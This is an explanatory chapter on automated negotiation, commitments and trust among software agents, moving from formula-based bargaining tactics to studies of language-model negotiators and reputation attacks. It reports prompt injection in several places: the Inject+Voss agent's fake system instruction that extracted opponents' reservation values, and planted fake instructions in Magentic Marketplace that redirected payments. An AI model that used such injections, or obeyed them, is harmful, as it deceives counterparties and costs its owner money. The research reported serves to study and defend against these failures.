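Even when agents share a vocabulary and a set of rules, many deals usually remain possible. In the flour example, the two bakeries still had to choose one of the 110 remaining deals. An auction can settle a price among many bidders, as it did at the fish market. Two parties with several points to settle usually negotiate instead.

Suppose a bicycle shop's agent wants to buy 100 helmets from a wholesaler's agent. Five things define their negotiation:

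- The issues are the price, from 10 to 20 euros a helmet, and the delivery time, from 1 to 11 days.
- The protocol determines who may make an offer at each point and how the talks can end.
- Each agent's preferences give every possible deal a score.
- Each agent has a deadline, after which it stops negotiating.
- Each agent has a fallback, which is what it will do if the talks fail.

The fallback determines an agent's reservation value, the worst terms it will accept. If another supplier charges 20 euros and takes 11 days, the shop has no reason to accept anything worse from the wholesaler.

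Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, describe a system of negotiating agents that prepares quotes for British Telecom's network customers. The customer-service agent bargains with outside firms that check customers' credit. They negotiate over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. The agents don't know each other's preferences or limits, or whether any deal would suit both sides.

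### Trading one issue against another

In their model, an agent scores each issue from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), multiplies each score by a weight for the issue's importance, and adds up the results. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a cycling festival is about to start and the shop loses sales every day it has no helmets. The shop gives delivery a weight of 0.7 and price 0.3. The wholesaler has idle vans, so it gives price 0.7 and delivery 0.3.

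| Deal | Shop's score | Wholesaler's score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 euros, 6 days | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 18 euros, 1 day | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 20 euros, 1 day | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first deal sets both price and delivery time halfway between what the two agents want, but both agents prefer either of the other two deals. If the shop pays one euro more for delivery one day sooner, it loses 0.03 on price and gains 0.07 on delivery. The wholesaler gains 0.07 on price and loses 0.03 on delivery, so each swap leaves both agents 0.04 better off. Five of these swaps take them from the first deal to the last.

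A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. Here, the efficient deals have either one-day delivery at any price or a price of 20 euros with any delivery time. Dignum and Dignum give a similar example from furniture removal, where the customer pays less by waiting until a lorry is going the right way.

If both agents revealed their scores, a program could calculate an efficient deal. But a wholesaler that knew the shop's scores and fallback could offer terms barely better than the fallback. Sierra and colleagues therefore assume that agents keep this information private and must find a deal by exchanging offers.

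### Alternating offers

Under the alternating-offers protocol, one agent makes an offer. The other can accept it, make a counter-offer or end the talks. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, define several families of tactics for choosing the next offer. In the best-known family, the offer depends on how much time is left. For a buyer bargaining over price:

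offer(t) = min + a(t) × (max − min)

a(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/b)

Here min and max are the limits of the buyer's range, t is the time since the talks began and T is the deadline. The constant k sets the opening offer, and b controls how fast the buyer concedes. With a range of 10 to 20 euros, k = 0 and T = 10, the offers are:

| | t = 0 | t = 5 | t = 8 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | 10.00 | 10.31 | 13.28 | 20.00 |
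| b = 1 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 18.00 | 20.00 |
| b = 5 | 10.00 | 18.71 | 19.56 | 20.00 |

Researchers call tactics with b below 1 "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers, and those with b above 1 "conceder".

A seller uses the same function but starts at its maximum and comes down. Suppose the helmets must arrive in one day. Fast delivery costs the wholesaler more, so it won't go below 14 euros, and it opens near 24. It concedes at a steady rate (b = 1) and has the same deadline as the shop. Each agent accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the one it is about to make.

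| Time | Agent | Shop concedes steadily (b = 1) | Shop holds back (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shop | Offers 10 | Offers 10.00 |
| 1 | Wholesaler | Asks 23 | Asks 23 |
| 2 | Shop | Offers 12 | Offers 10.00 |
| 3 | Wholesaler | Asks 21 | Asks 21 |
| 4 | Shop | Offers 14 | Offers 10.10 |
| 5 | Wholesaler | Asks 19 | Asks 19 |
| 6 | Shop | Offers 16 | Offers 10.78 |
| 7 | Wholesaler | Asks 17 | Asks 17 |
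| 8 | Shop | Accepts 17 | Offers 13.28 |
| 9 | Wholesaler | | Asks 15 |
| 10 | Shop | | Accepts 15 |

In the first exchange, the shop accepts 17 euros at time 8 because it was about to offer 18. By holding back, it saves 2 euros a helmet. If the wholesaler also holds back, with b = 0.2, it still asks for 18.10 euros at time 9. The shop then has to accept, because it has reached its deadline and would pay up to 20.

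Sierra and colleagues proved that two agents using these tactics always reach a deal if their ranges overlap and they have the same deadline, but they may not if their deadlines differ. Suppose the wholesaler concedes slowly and has until time 20, while the shop has only until time 10. When the shop makes its final offer of 20 euros, the wholesaler refuses because it is about to ask for 23.50. The shop leaves, although any price from 14 to 20 euros would have suited both.

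### Resources and imitation

An agent's urgency can also depend on how many partners it has. In one version of the model, the agent keeps recalculating its deadline:

T = current time + μ × n² / m

Here n is the number of agents the shop is negotiating with, m is the total number of messages so far, and μ is the time it considers reasonable to spend on one partner. With four wholesalers and four messages in each conversation, the shop allows another μ × 16/16, or μ. With one wholesaler and four messages, it allows only μ/4, so it concedes sooner.

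Imitative tactics copy the other side's concessions. If the wholesaler comes down from 20 to 18 euros, a shop that copies the proportion multiplies its last offer by 20/18, raising it from 12 to 13.33. Proportional imitation favours buyers because they start from lower numbers. If the shop goes up from 10 to 12 euros, a wholesaler that last asked for 24 multiplies that by 10/12 and drops to 20, conceding 4 euros in return for 2. Faratin and colleagues found that buyers did better than sellers in their simulations, and traced part of the difference to this effect. Two imitators without a deadline might never finish, since neither has to move first.

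An agent can combine tactics by taking a weighted average of the offers they produce. If a time-based tactic produces an offer of 13 euros, an imitative one produces 15, and the first has three times the weight, the agent offers 13.50. A strategy in this model is a rule for changing the weights during the negotiation, for example to rely less on imitation as the deadline approaches.

To compare the tactics, Faratin and colleagues had one buyer and one seller bargain over price in many randomly generated settings. When there was plenty of time, agents that conceded at a fairly steady rate did best on average. Boulware agents got good prices when they reached a deal, but they reached far fewer deals, as expected when the two sides' deadlines can differ. They also sent the most messages, and once the researchers subtracted a penalty for each message, the fast conceders did better than they did.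 These rankings depend on the opponents, which came in equal numbers from each family of tactics, and holding back would work better in a market full of fast conceders.

### Offers on several issues

When agents negotiate over more than one issue, many different offers have the same score for the agent that makes them. *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance* (Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues, 2016) uses a common method for choosing among them. The agent gradually lowers the score it demands, using the same kind of time function. It then proposes whichever offer with that score is most similar to the other side's last offer.

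Suppose the shop now demands a score of 0.70. It could ask for a price of 10 euros and delivery in 5.3 days, but that offer would score only 0.13 for the wholesaler. If the wholesaler's last offer was 20 euros and 4 days, the most similar offer that gives the shop 0.70 is about 18.90 euros and 1.5 days. This offer raises the wholesaler's score to 0.64 without lowering the shop's, and the shop can find it without knowing the wholesaler's weights.

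Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues apply this method to teams, such as a couple buying a house or two bakeries bargaining with a mill. A team can let one member negotiate for everyone, which takes the fewest messages. But that member doesn't know the others' scores and may accept a deal they would refuse. The team can instead vote on each offer or require unanimity, with a mediator to run the process. The mediator doesn't simply add up the members' scores, because members could exaggerate their preferences to influence the result.

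### Estimating what the other side wants

An agent can also try to estimate the other side's weights from its offers. Suppose the wholesaler asks for 20 euros and 11 days, then 20 and 8, then 20 and 5, then 19 and 4. The price stayed the same in two of the three steps, while the delivery time changed in all of them. The shop can start with a weight of 0.5 for each issue and add 0.1 each time that issue's value stays the same. That gives 0.7 for price and 0.5 for delivery, or 0.58 and 0.42 after rescaling to add up to 1. With more offers, the estimate may move closer to the true weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

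HardHeaded, the program that won the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition in 2011, used a method of this kind. In this annual contest, programs have bargained with opponents whose preferences they don't know. Such methods assume that an agent concedes first on what it cares about least. A wholesaler that expects the shop to be counting could hold firm on an unimportant issue and later demand a large concession in return for giving way on it.

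Reservation values are harder to estimate. In the price exchange above, the wholesaler asked for 23, 21 and 19 euros at times 1, 3 and 5. If the shop assumes that the wholesaler will keep conceding at this rate until time 10, it will predict a final price of 14 euros. But the same offers would fit a wholesaler with a limit of 9 euros and a deadline at time 15. The shop can't tell which case it faces without other information about the deadline.

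### Arguments that change an offer

Sometimes agents can't reach a deal by changing their offers. Suppose the wholesaler can't deliver in less than 6 days, and a local dealer offers the shop helmets at 19 euros with one-day delivery. The dealer's offer scores 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73 for the shop. Even if the wholesaler cut its price to 10 euros, its offer would score only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. To win the order, the wholesaler has to change how the shop compares the two offers.

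In argumentation-based negotiation, agents can add threats, promises of rewards and reasons to their offers. Suppose the dealer's offer is worth 200 euros more to the shop than the wholesaler's. The wholesaler could threaten to stop supplying tyres, which would cost the shop 500 euros. The shop should give in only if it thinks the wholesaler is more than 40% likely (200/500) to do this. If the wholesaler instead promises 400 euros off the next order, the shop should accept only if it thinks the wholesaler is more than 50% likely to give the discount. Threats and promises work by changing the consequences of a choice, so they have little effect when they come from an agent that doesn't keep its word.

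Reasons can change an agent's beliefs, and through them its preferences. Suppose the two agents exchange three arguments:

- A, from the shop: each day of delay costs us sales, because the cycling festival starts tomorrow.
- B, from the wholesaler: the organisers have postponed the festival for a month.
- C, from the shop: they have postponed only the children's ride.

Dung's theory, which also underlies the arguments over word meanings, represents a debate as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept works in rounds. The agent accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. If the only attacks are B on A and C on B, the agent accepts C, rejects B, and then accepts A. Dung calls the set of accepted arguments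 the grounded extension.

Before the shop sends C, nothing attacks B, so the shop accepts B and rejects A. It no longer needs the helmets urgently and changes its weights to 0.8 for price and 0.2 for delivery. After C arrives, nothing attacks C, so the shop accepts C and rejects B. A has no other attacker, so the shop accepts A again and returns to its original weights. The table compares the dealer's offer with the wholesaler's offer of 16 euros and 6 days.

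| Arguments so far | Accepted | Dealer's offer | Wholesaler's offer | Shop's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 0.28 | 0.42 | Accepts the wholesaler's offer, or asks for a lower price |
| A, B and C | A and C | 0.73 | 0.47 | Buys from the dealer |

The agents may also reach a stalemate. If A and B attack each other because each agent cites a different website, no argument is free from attack, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung's theory also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict and can answer every attack on them. Here there are two, one containing A and the other B. The theory doesn't determine which to choose, so the shop would do better to ask the festival's organisers.

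The theory also doesn't test whether an argument is true. If the wholesaler invents the postponement and the shop doesn't check, B stands. Dignum and Dignum consider argumentation most useful when agents cooperate, such as when experts decide whether an elderly patient should have surgery. One expert may know of a less invasive technique that changes the risks they are all weighing. The agents must be able to trace how one argument supports or refutes another, and Dignum and Dignum described language-model agents as notoriously weak at this.

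### A competition between language-model negotiators

A language-model agent can bargain without a formula for its offers. Its owner describes the goals in ordinary language, and the agent writes its own offers and reasons. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find out which instructions work best. The researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini.

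Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In the chair sale, any gain for one side was a loss for the other. The rental contract and job offer each involved several issues, so the agents could create value through trades like the one between price and delivery. The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, how the other side felt about the talks, and how many turns the talks took. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

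Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often. In the settings with several issues, they also earned more points overall, although they earned fewer in the deals they reached. In a hypothetical case, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations at 100 points each averages 80 points per negotiation, while one that closes 50% at 130 points each averages 65. Dominant agents did better in the deals they reached but created less value with the other side. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to be ruthless, often ended up with nothing because other agents walked away.

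The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. All the agents ran on the same small model, which might respond to politeness differently from other models. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. An agent in that position may stay in the talks however rudely the other side behaves.

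The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before each negotiation by working through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. A programmer has to do much of this work for Faratin and colleagues' agents. In the first analysis, the winning agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

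An agent called Inject+Voss claimed the most value by tricking its opponents. In a message made to look like a system instruction, it asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the sender would not see the answers. An agent that complied revealed its reservation value. Inject+Voss then pressed for those terms, asking how it was supposed to accept anything worse. Its opponents rated the experience so poorly that it ranked in the bottom 4% on that measure and did not win the overall prize.

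### Choosing among many sellers

In a market, a buyer must find and compare sellers as well as bargain with them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole process in Microsoft's open-source simulated market, where customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The tests used invented restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

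A customer might want certain dishes and a restaurant with parking. Its utility from a purchase is:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs 12 euros on average, its value is 24. A customer that requires parking gains 11 if it pays 13 euros at a restaurant with parking, but loses 9 if it pays 9 euros at one without. Accepting a cheap offer can therefore be worse than buying nothing, so an agent has to ask about details that the search results leave out.

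When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse with ordinary search. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

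One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Across the models, they chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 60% to 13.3%, or about 4.5 times. These rates don't measure how much customers lost, which depends on how much the proposals differ. If offers of 8, 10 and 12 euros for the same meal arrive in random order, an agent that takes the first pays 10 euros on average, while one that compares them pays 8. Businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from lowering prices.

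The researchers also let businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and fake system instructions telling agents to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have different weaknesses.

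A weak or careless agent can cost its owner money. In the retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the two sides' agents had been equally capable. In one case, a buyer hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone that normally cost 1,000, but the agent negotiated a discount and bought it for 900.

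Language-model agents can still bargain well. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* reports agents that outperformed trained business students. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. People and language models earned similar amounts. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. Aggression evidently worked better there than in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, perhaps because a rejected proposal did less harm than a failed negotiation.

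### Combining language models with explicit rules

The older methods can prevent some of these failures if a conventional program controls the decisions and a language model handles the conversation. The iPhone buyer's program could store a limit of 500 dollars and block any payment above it, whatever the model had agreed to. This is regimentation applied to an owner's own agent. The owner may lose some deals this way, since a buyer who hopes to pay 500 might be willing to pay 550, so the program needs the true reservation value.

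The shop's program can also keep the limit of 20 euros out of the model's instructions. It would calculate the next offer, say 14 euros, and give the model only that figure to present. A trick like Inject+Voss's could then reveal only the 14 euros, which the wholesaler is about to hear anyway. The wholesaler could still try to estimate the limit from the pattern of offers.

A similar program could counter the bias towards first proposals by waiting until all the businesses had replied or a deadline had passed, then calculating each proposal's utility and choosing the highest. The result would still depend on accurate information. If the model accepts a restaurant's false claim about parking, the program will give that restaurant a fit of 1 and may choose it.

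Explicit scores also restrict the agents to deals that somebody anticipated. A language-model agent for the wholesaler might suggest lending the shop 20 display helmets today and delivering the rest next week. That could suit both sides better than any combination of price and delivery time, but the shop's program has no score for it. A language model could supply one, but a persuasive wholesaler might influence it to set the score too high. The shop's owner may prefer to score unfamiliar deals personally.

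## How agreements are kept

Suppose a café's agent orders 20 kilos of coffee beans from a roaster's agent for 400 euros, payable in advance. The beans cost the roaster 340 euros, so it earns 60 euros if it delivers and 400 if it keeps the money and sends nothing. Both agents have signed the deal, which proves who made it but doesn't change these figures. A self-interested roaster will default unless defaulting costs it more than 340 euros.

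The marketplace can create such a cost by monitoring deliveries and fining defaulters, or by taking a deposit from the roaster. The café can also pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the beans arrive. Even without a third party, the café can threaten to buy elsewhere. Suppose it orders every month from a roaster that delivers, with a 90% chance each month that it will need beans again the next. The roaster's expected profit from future orders is then 60 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 540 euros, so it should deliver. If the chance is only 80%, the expected profit falls to 240 euros and the roaster should default.

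A café that needs beans only once cannot make that threat. It is safer if the roaster's other customers will hear about a default, but those customers need a way to tell a broken agreement from a false complaint.

### One sale as a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as something one agent, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, within a context such as a marketplace. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, later stressed that most commitments are conditional. The usual notation leaves out the context:

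C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to bringing about the result if the condition comes true. When the roaster's agent offers the beans, it creates this commitment:

C(roaster, café, 400 euros paid by Friday, 20 kilos delivered by Tuesday)

| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The roaster makes the offer | Conditional: the roaster doesn't owe the beans yet |
| Friday passes without payment | Expired |
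| The café pays on Thursday | Detached: the roaster now owes the beans |
| The beans arrive on Monday | Discharged |
| Tuesday passes without beans | Violated |
| The café says it no longer wants the beans | Released |
| Another roaster takes over the order | Delegated: the debtor changes |

The roaster can also deliver before the café pays, which discharges the commitment at once. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor that cancels before the condition comes true ends the commitment without violating it, but cancelling afterwards is a violation.

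Singh's 1999 list of operations also specifies who may perform each one. Only the creditor or the context can release the debtor. The new debtor or the context can carry out a delegation, and the list doesn't require the creditor's consent. A roaster the café has never heard of could therefore end up owing it the beans, unless the marketplace has a policy against this. Singh compares the context to a court of appeals, which settles disputes between the two sides.

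A program that tracks these states must match each event to the right commitment. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives the example of a commitment that begins with an order for figs and ends with a payment for jam. If the café has ordered two lots of beans, the messages need order numbers, or one delivery might appear to discharge both commitments.

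### Public messages and smart contracts

Singh's objection to FIPA-ACL, that outsiders can't inspect an agent's beliefs and intentions, doesn't apply to commitments. The café, or anyone else who can see the roaster's offer, the payment and the delivery record, can work out the state of the commitment without knowing whether the roaster ever meant to deliver.

The same approach covers statements of fact. If the roaster's agent writes that the beans were roasted this week, it commits to that being true, which Singh calls a dialectical commitment. A roasting log with an older date would show that the claim was false, whatever the agent believed.

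The two sides may still see different events. If the delivery firm's confirmation reaches the roaster but not the café, the roaster will record the commitment as discharged while the café records a violation. The agreement should therefore specify whose record counts.

A smart contract can carry out part of the agreement automatically. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and can hold and transfer digital money under fixed conditions. The café's smart contract could hold the 400 euros, pay the roaster when the delivery firm signs a confirmation, and refund the café if no confirmation arrives by Tuesday. Neither side could then keep the money by refusing to act.

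But like an electronic institution, the program can act only on what someone reports to it, and a signed confirmation doesn't prove that the sack contains fresh beans. If a snowstorm delays the delivery until Wednesday, the program refunds the café unless the programmer provided for that case. Release and delegation are also possible only if the code provides for them. The café no longer has to trust the roaster with its money, but it has to trust the delivery firm and the programmer.

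An escrow service can pay an independent evaluator to check the goods, but this makes sense only for larger purchases. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments by AI agents and found a median payment of one cent. They point out that evaluators' fees and minimum amounts, which can be as high as a dollar, are far larger.

### Promises made by language models

A language-model agent may make a promise in a chat without recording who can cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulated company chat. An employee asked a shared assistant to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. The assistant promised to do so, and in most episodes somebody then tried to cancel the promise. Under the researchers' rule, which follows Singh, only the employee, someone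 the employee had named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy could release the assistant.

Smaller models often lost track of a valid release. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the employee had directly cancelled it, though it had usually acknowledged the cancellation. Larger models kept track of the conversation but accepted releases from the wrong people. Without a policy on releases, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%.

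The researchers then gave five of the models a ledger to record each promise and any change in its status. The table shows how often the models did everything right, with and without a paragraph explaining who may release a promise.

| Correct runs | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
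| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

With the ledger, four of the five models almost stopped carrying out promises after a valid release. But the ledger alone did little to improve overall accuracy, because the models also recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42–85% of runs. They needed the rule as well as the ledger. This qualifies Liu's proposal that both parties keep ledgers of their commitments, since two carefully kept ledgers can contain the same mistake.

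Delegation requires similar records. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), an agent that delegates part of a job remains responsible to its own client for that part. The other agent owes nothing until it accepts. It must submit evidence with its result, and the delegating agent checks this evidence before marking the commitment as discharged. If the other agent fails, the delegating agent can look for a replacement.

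This scheme beat other methods of coordinating language-model agents by up to 18.7 points on task performance. It also gained 10.2 points on a responsibility score, which combines task completion with how well agents reported and handled failures. The agents in these tests shared a mission, so unlike the roaster, none of them stood to gain by submitting false evidence.

### Estimating reliability from past agreements

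Once an agent can tell which agreements another has kept, it can use them to estimate whether the next one is safe. Suppose the roaster keeps each agreement with some unknown probability p. Before the café has any experience, it treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of seeing r kept agreements and s broken ones, in a particular order, is p^r(1 − p)^s. The café weights each value of p by this probability and takes the average:

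estimate = ∫ p^(r+1)(1 − p)^s dp / ∫ p^r(1 − p)^s dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since the integral of p^a(1 − p)^b over that range is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, most of the terms cancel and leave

estimate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

Researchers call this the beta estimate, after the probability distribution that the weighted values of p form. With 8 agreements kept and 2 broken, it is 9/12, or 0.75. With no experience, it is 0.5. Two agreements kept and none broken also give 0.75, but ten agreements are better evidence than two, so the café should store the counts as well as the estimate.

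The formula treats old and new agreements alike, although the roaster may have changed hands. To give recent agreements more weight, the café can multiply its existing counts by 0.9 before adding each new result. If the roaster kept eight agreements and then broke two, the estimate is 0.66 instead of 0.75. If it broke two and then kept eight, the estimate is 0.79. This discounting also limits how much trust an agent can earn, because the count of kept agreements can never exceed 10. Even a perfect record can't raise the estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92.

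The café can add other customers' reports to its own counts, after multiplying each report by a weight for the witness's reliability. For example, the roaster may have kept both of its agreements with the café, while a bakery reports that the roaster kept 2 agreements with the bakery and broke 8.

| Weight of the bakery's report | Kept | Broken | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
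| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.36 |

The weight can be based on the accuracy of the bakery's earlier reports. RepVote, one of the reporting mechanisms that Ye and Steinhardt tested, uses a formula of the same form.

### Social relations and degrees of failure

An agent that has been accurate in the past may still have a motive to lie now. Sierra and colleagues wanted trust models to account for relations between agents, since an agent may cheat to favour a friend. They also wanted these models to determine how an earlier agreement is relevant to a new, different one.

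Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra had built ReGreT, a model published in 2001, around social relations. It scores an agent's direct experience and the agent's reputation from −1 to 1, and combines them as follows:

trust = d × direct experience + (1 − d) × reputation

Here d is the reliability of direct experience, from 0 to 1. It grows with the number of past deals and shrinks if their outcomes varied widely. If the café's few deals with the roaster average 0.6 with a reliability of 0.3, and the roaster's reputation is −0.2, the result is 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04. With a reliability of 0.9, the result would be 0.52.

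ReGreT can judge a witness using a map of which agents cooperate, compete or trade with each other. If the bakery and the roaster work closely together, a rule gives the bakery's praise of the roaster little weight. When there are no useful witnesses, the model can estimate an agent's reputation from its partners' behaviour or from its role in an institution. The café might trust a member of a roasters' guild slightly more than a complete stranger.

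The model that Sierra and John Debenham presented in 2006 concentrates on how closely the outcome matches the agreement. The café lists the possible outcomes and gives each one an ideal probability, P_I, and a probability it actually expects, P. Trust is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions:

trust = 1 − Σ P_I × log₂(P_I/P)

Suppose the café wants delivery on Monday but would accept Tuesday one time in five.

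| | Monday | Tuesday | Never | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café's ideal | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Roaster A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Roaster B | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.96 |

A count of agreements kept exactly would rank roaster A higher, because it delivers on Monday more often. The information-based model ranks roaster B higher, because B always delivers, though sometimes a day late. The model can also apply experience from one kind of deal to similar ones, so a late delivery of tea would slightly lower the café's trust in a delivery of coffee. Old information gradually loses influence unless new evidence replaces it.

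ReGreT helps a buyer judge a seller it has never dealt with, but it needs information about who works with whom, which firms may conceal. Sierra and Debenham's model makes better use of a long relationship, but with only two or three past deals, the café would be largely guessing at the probabilities.

### Norms and trust in a loop

A trust estimate also helps an agent choose the terms of its next agreement. Suppose the café pays 400 euros in advance for beans worth 500 euros to it. It gains 100 euros if the roaster delivers and loses 400 if the roaster defaults. If t is the café's estimate of the probability that the roaster will deliver, the café breaks even when 100t = 400(1 − t), so without protection it should order only if t is at least 0.8.

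The café can accept a less trusted supplier if it receives a deposit when the supplier defaults. To break even, it needs a deposit of at least 400 − 100t/(1 − t) euros, where t is the supplier's trust estimate. That is 300 euros for a newcomer with an estimate of 0.5 and 100 euros for the roaster with 8 kept agreements and 2 broken. If the roaster delivers this time, its estimate rises to 10/13 and the next deposit falls to 67 euros. If it defaults, its estimate falls to 9/13 and the next deposit rises to 175 euros.

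Norms and trust affect each other in a loop. An agreement's rules define what counts as a violation, monitoring supplies the evidence, and the resulting estimate of trust determines how strict the next agreement has to be. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes the same process in projects, where people's record of keeping or breaking commitments helps determine whether to create further ones.

The loop can mislead an agent that ignores the terms under which past agreements were made. A roaster that delivers with 300 euros at stake hasn't shown that it would deliver without a deposit. If the café keeps lowering the deposit, the roaster may eventually gain more by defaulting than by delivering. The café should record the deposit with each result and give more weight to agreements the roaster kept under looser terms. A high deposit can also keep out an honest newcomer with little cash and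 so prevent it from building a record.

### Attacks on a reputation

The beta estimate assumes that the roaster keeps each agreement with the same probability, independently of the others. But a dishonest agent chooses when to cheat, and it can also manipulate the record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the main attacks, and the table shows how four of them affect the estimate.

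| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whitewashing: an agent with 2 kept and 8 broken agreements takes a new name | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sybil attack: the same agent invents 20 customers, who each report one kept agreement | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Bad-mouthing: rivals add 10 false complaints to a record of 8 kept and 2 broken | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Oscillation: an agent keeps 50 small agreements, then defaults on a large one | 0.98 | 0.96 |

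Under the plain formula, an agent that has broken more agreements than it has kept can raise its estimate by taking a new name. One defence is to trust newcomers less, for example by using (r + 1)/(r + s + 5), which starts them at 0.2. The agent with the bad record would then have an estimate of 0.2 whether it kept its name or took a new one. But an honest newcomer would need 11 kept agreements to reach 0.75, instead of 2. "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" describes this need for newcomers to "pay their dues" as a social cost of names that are easy to replace.

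Lower weights for unknown witnesses don't stop a Sybil attack if identities are free. With a weight of 0.1, the attacker needs 200 invented customers instead of 20. A better defence limits the combined influence of all the identities, or counts only reports that come with proof of a purchase. Ranking agents partly by performance can also help. In a simulation in *Internet 3.0* (2025), a group of five to ten agents that mostly called each other gained far more in a ranking based only on usage than in one that also considered performance.

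Collusion between real firms is harder to detect because each has its own customers and history. Two roasters can praise each other or agree to complain about a third. ReGreT's map of social relations would help only if their cooperation were visible.

The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on a good record. After keeping 50 agreements worth 10 euros each, an agent can default on one worth 5,000 euros and still have an estimate of 0.96. If the café counted euros instead of agreements, with 10 euros as the unit, the estimate would fall to 51/552, or 0.09, but only after the café had lost the money. To limit the loss in advance, the café can treat small sales as weak evidence about large ones, increase its order sizes slowly, or use escrow for any order much larger than the seller's past deals.

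### Measurements from markets of AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard for public registers of AI agents on blockchains, went live in January 2026. It gives each agent an identity and lets others rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. It found about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3–15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and listed at least one service.

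The contract's code stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it. Anyone else can rate the agent without showing that a deal took place, so the owner can do so from another account. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings came with neither a payment record nor a link to a task. The code's built-in summary is a plain average, and ratings can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

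| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers in suspected coordinated groups | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
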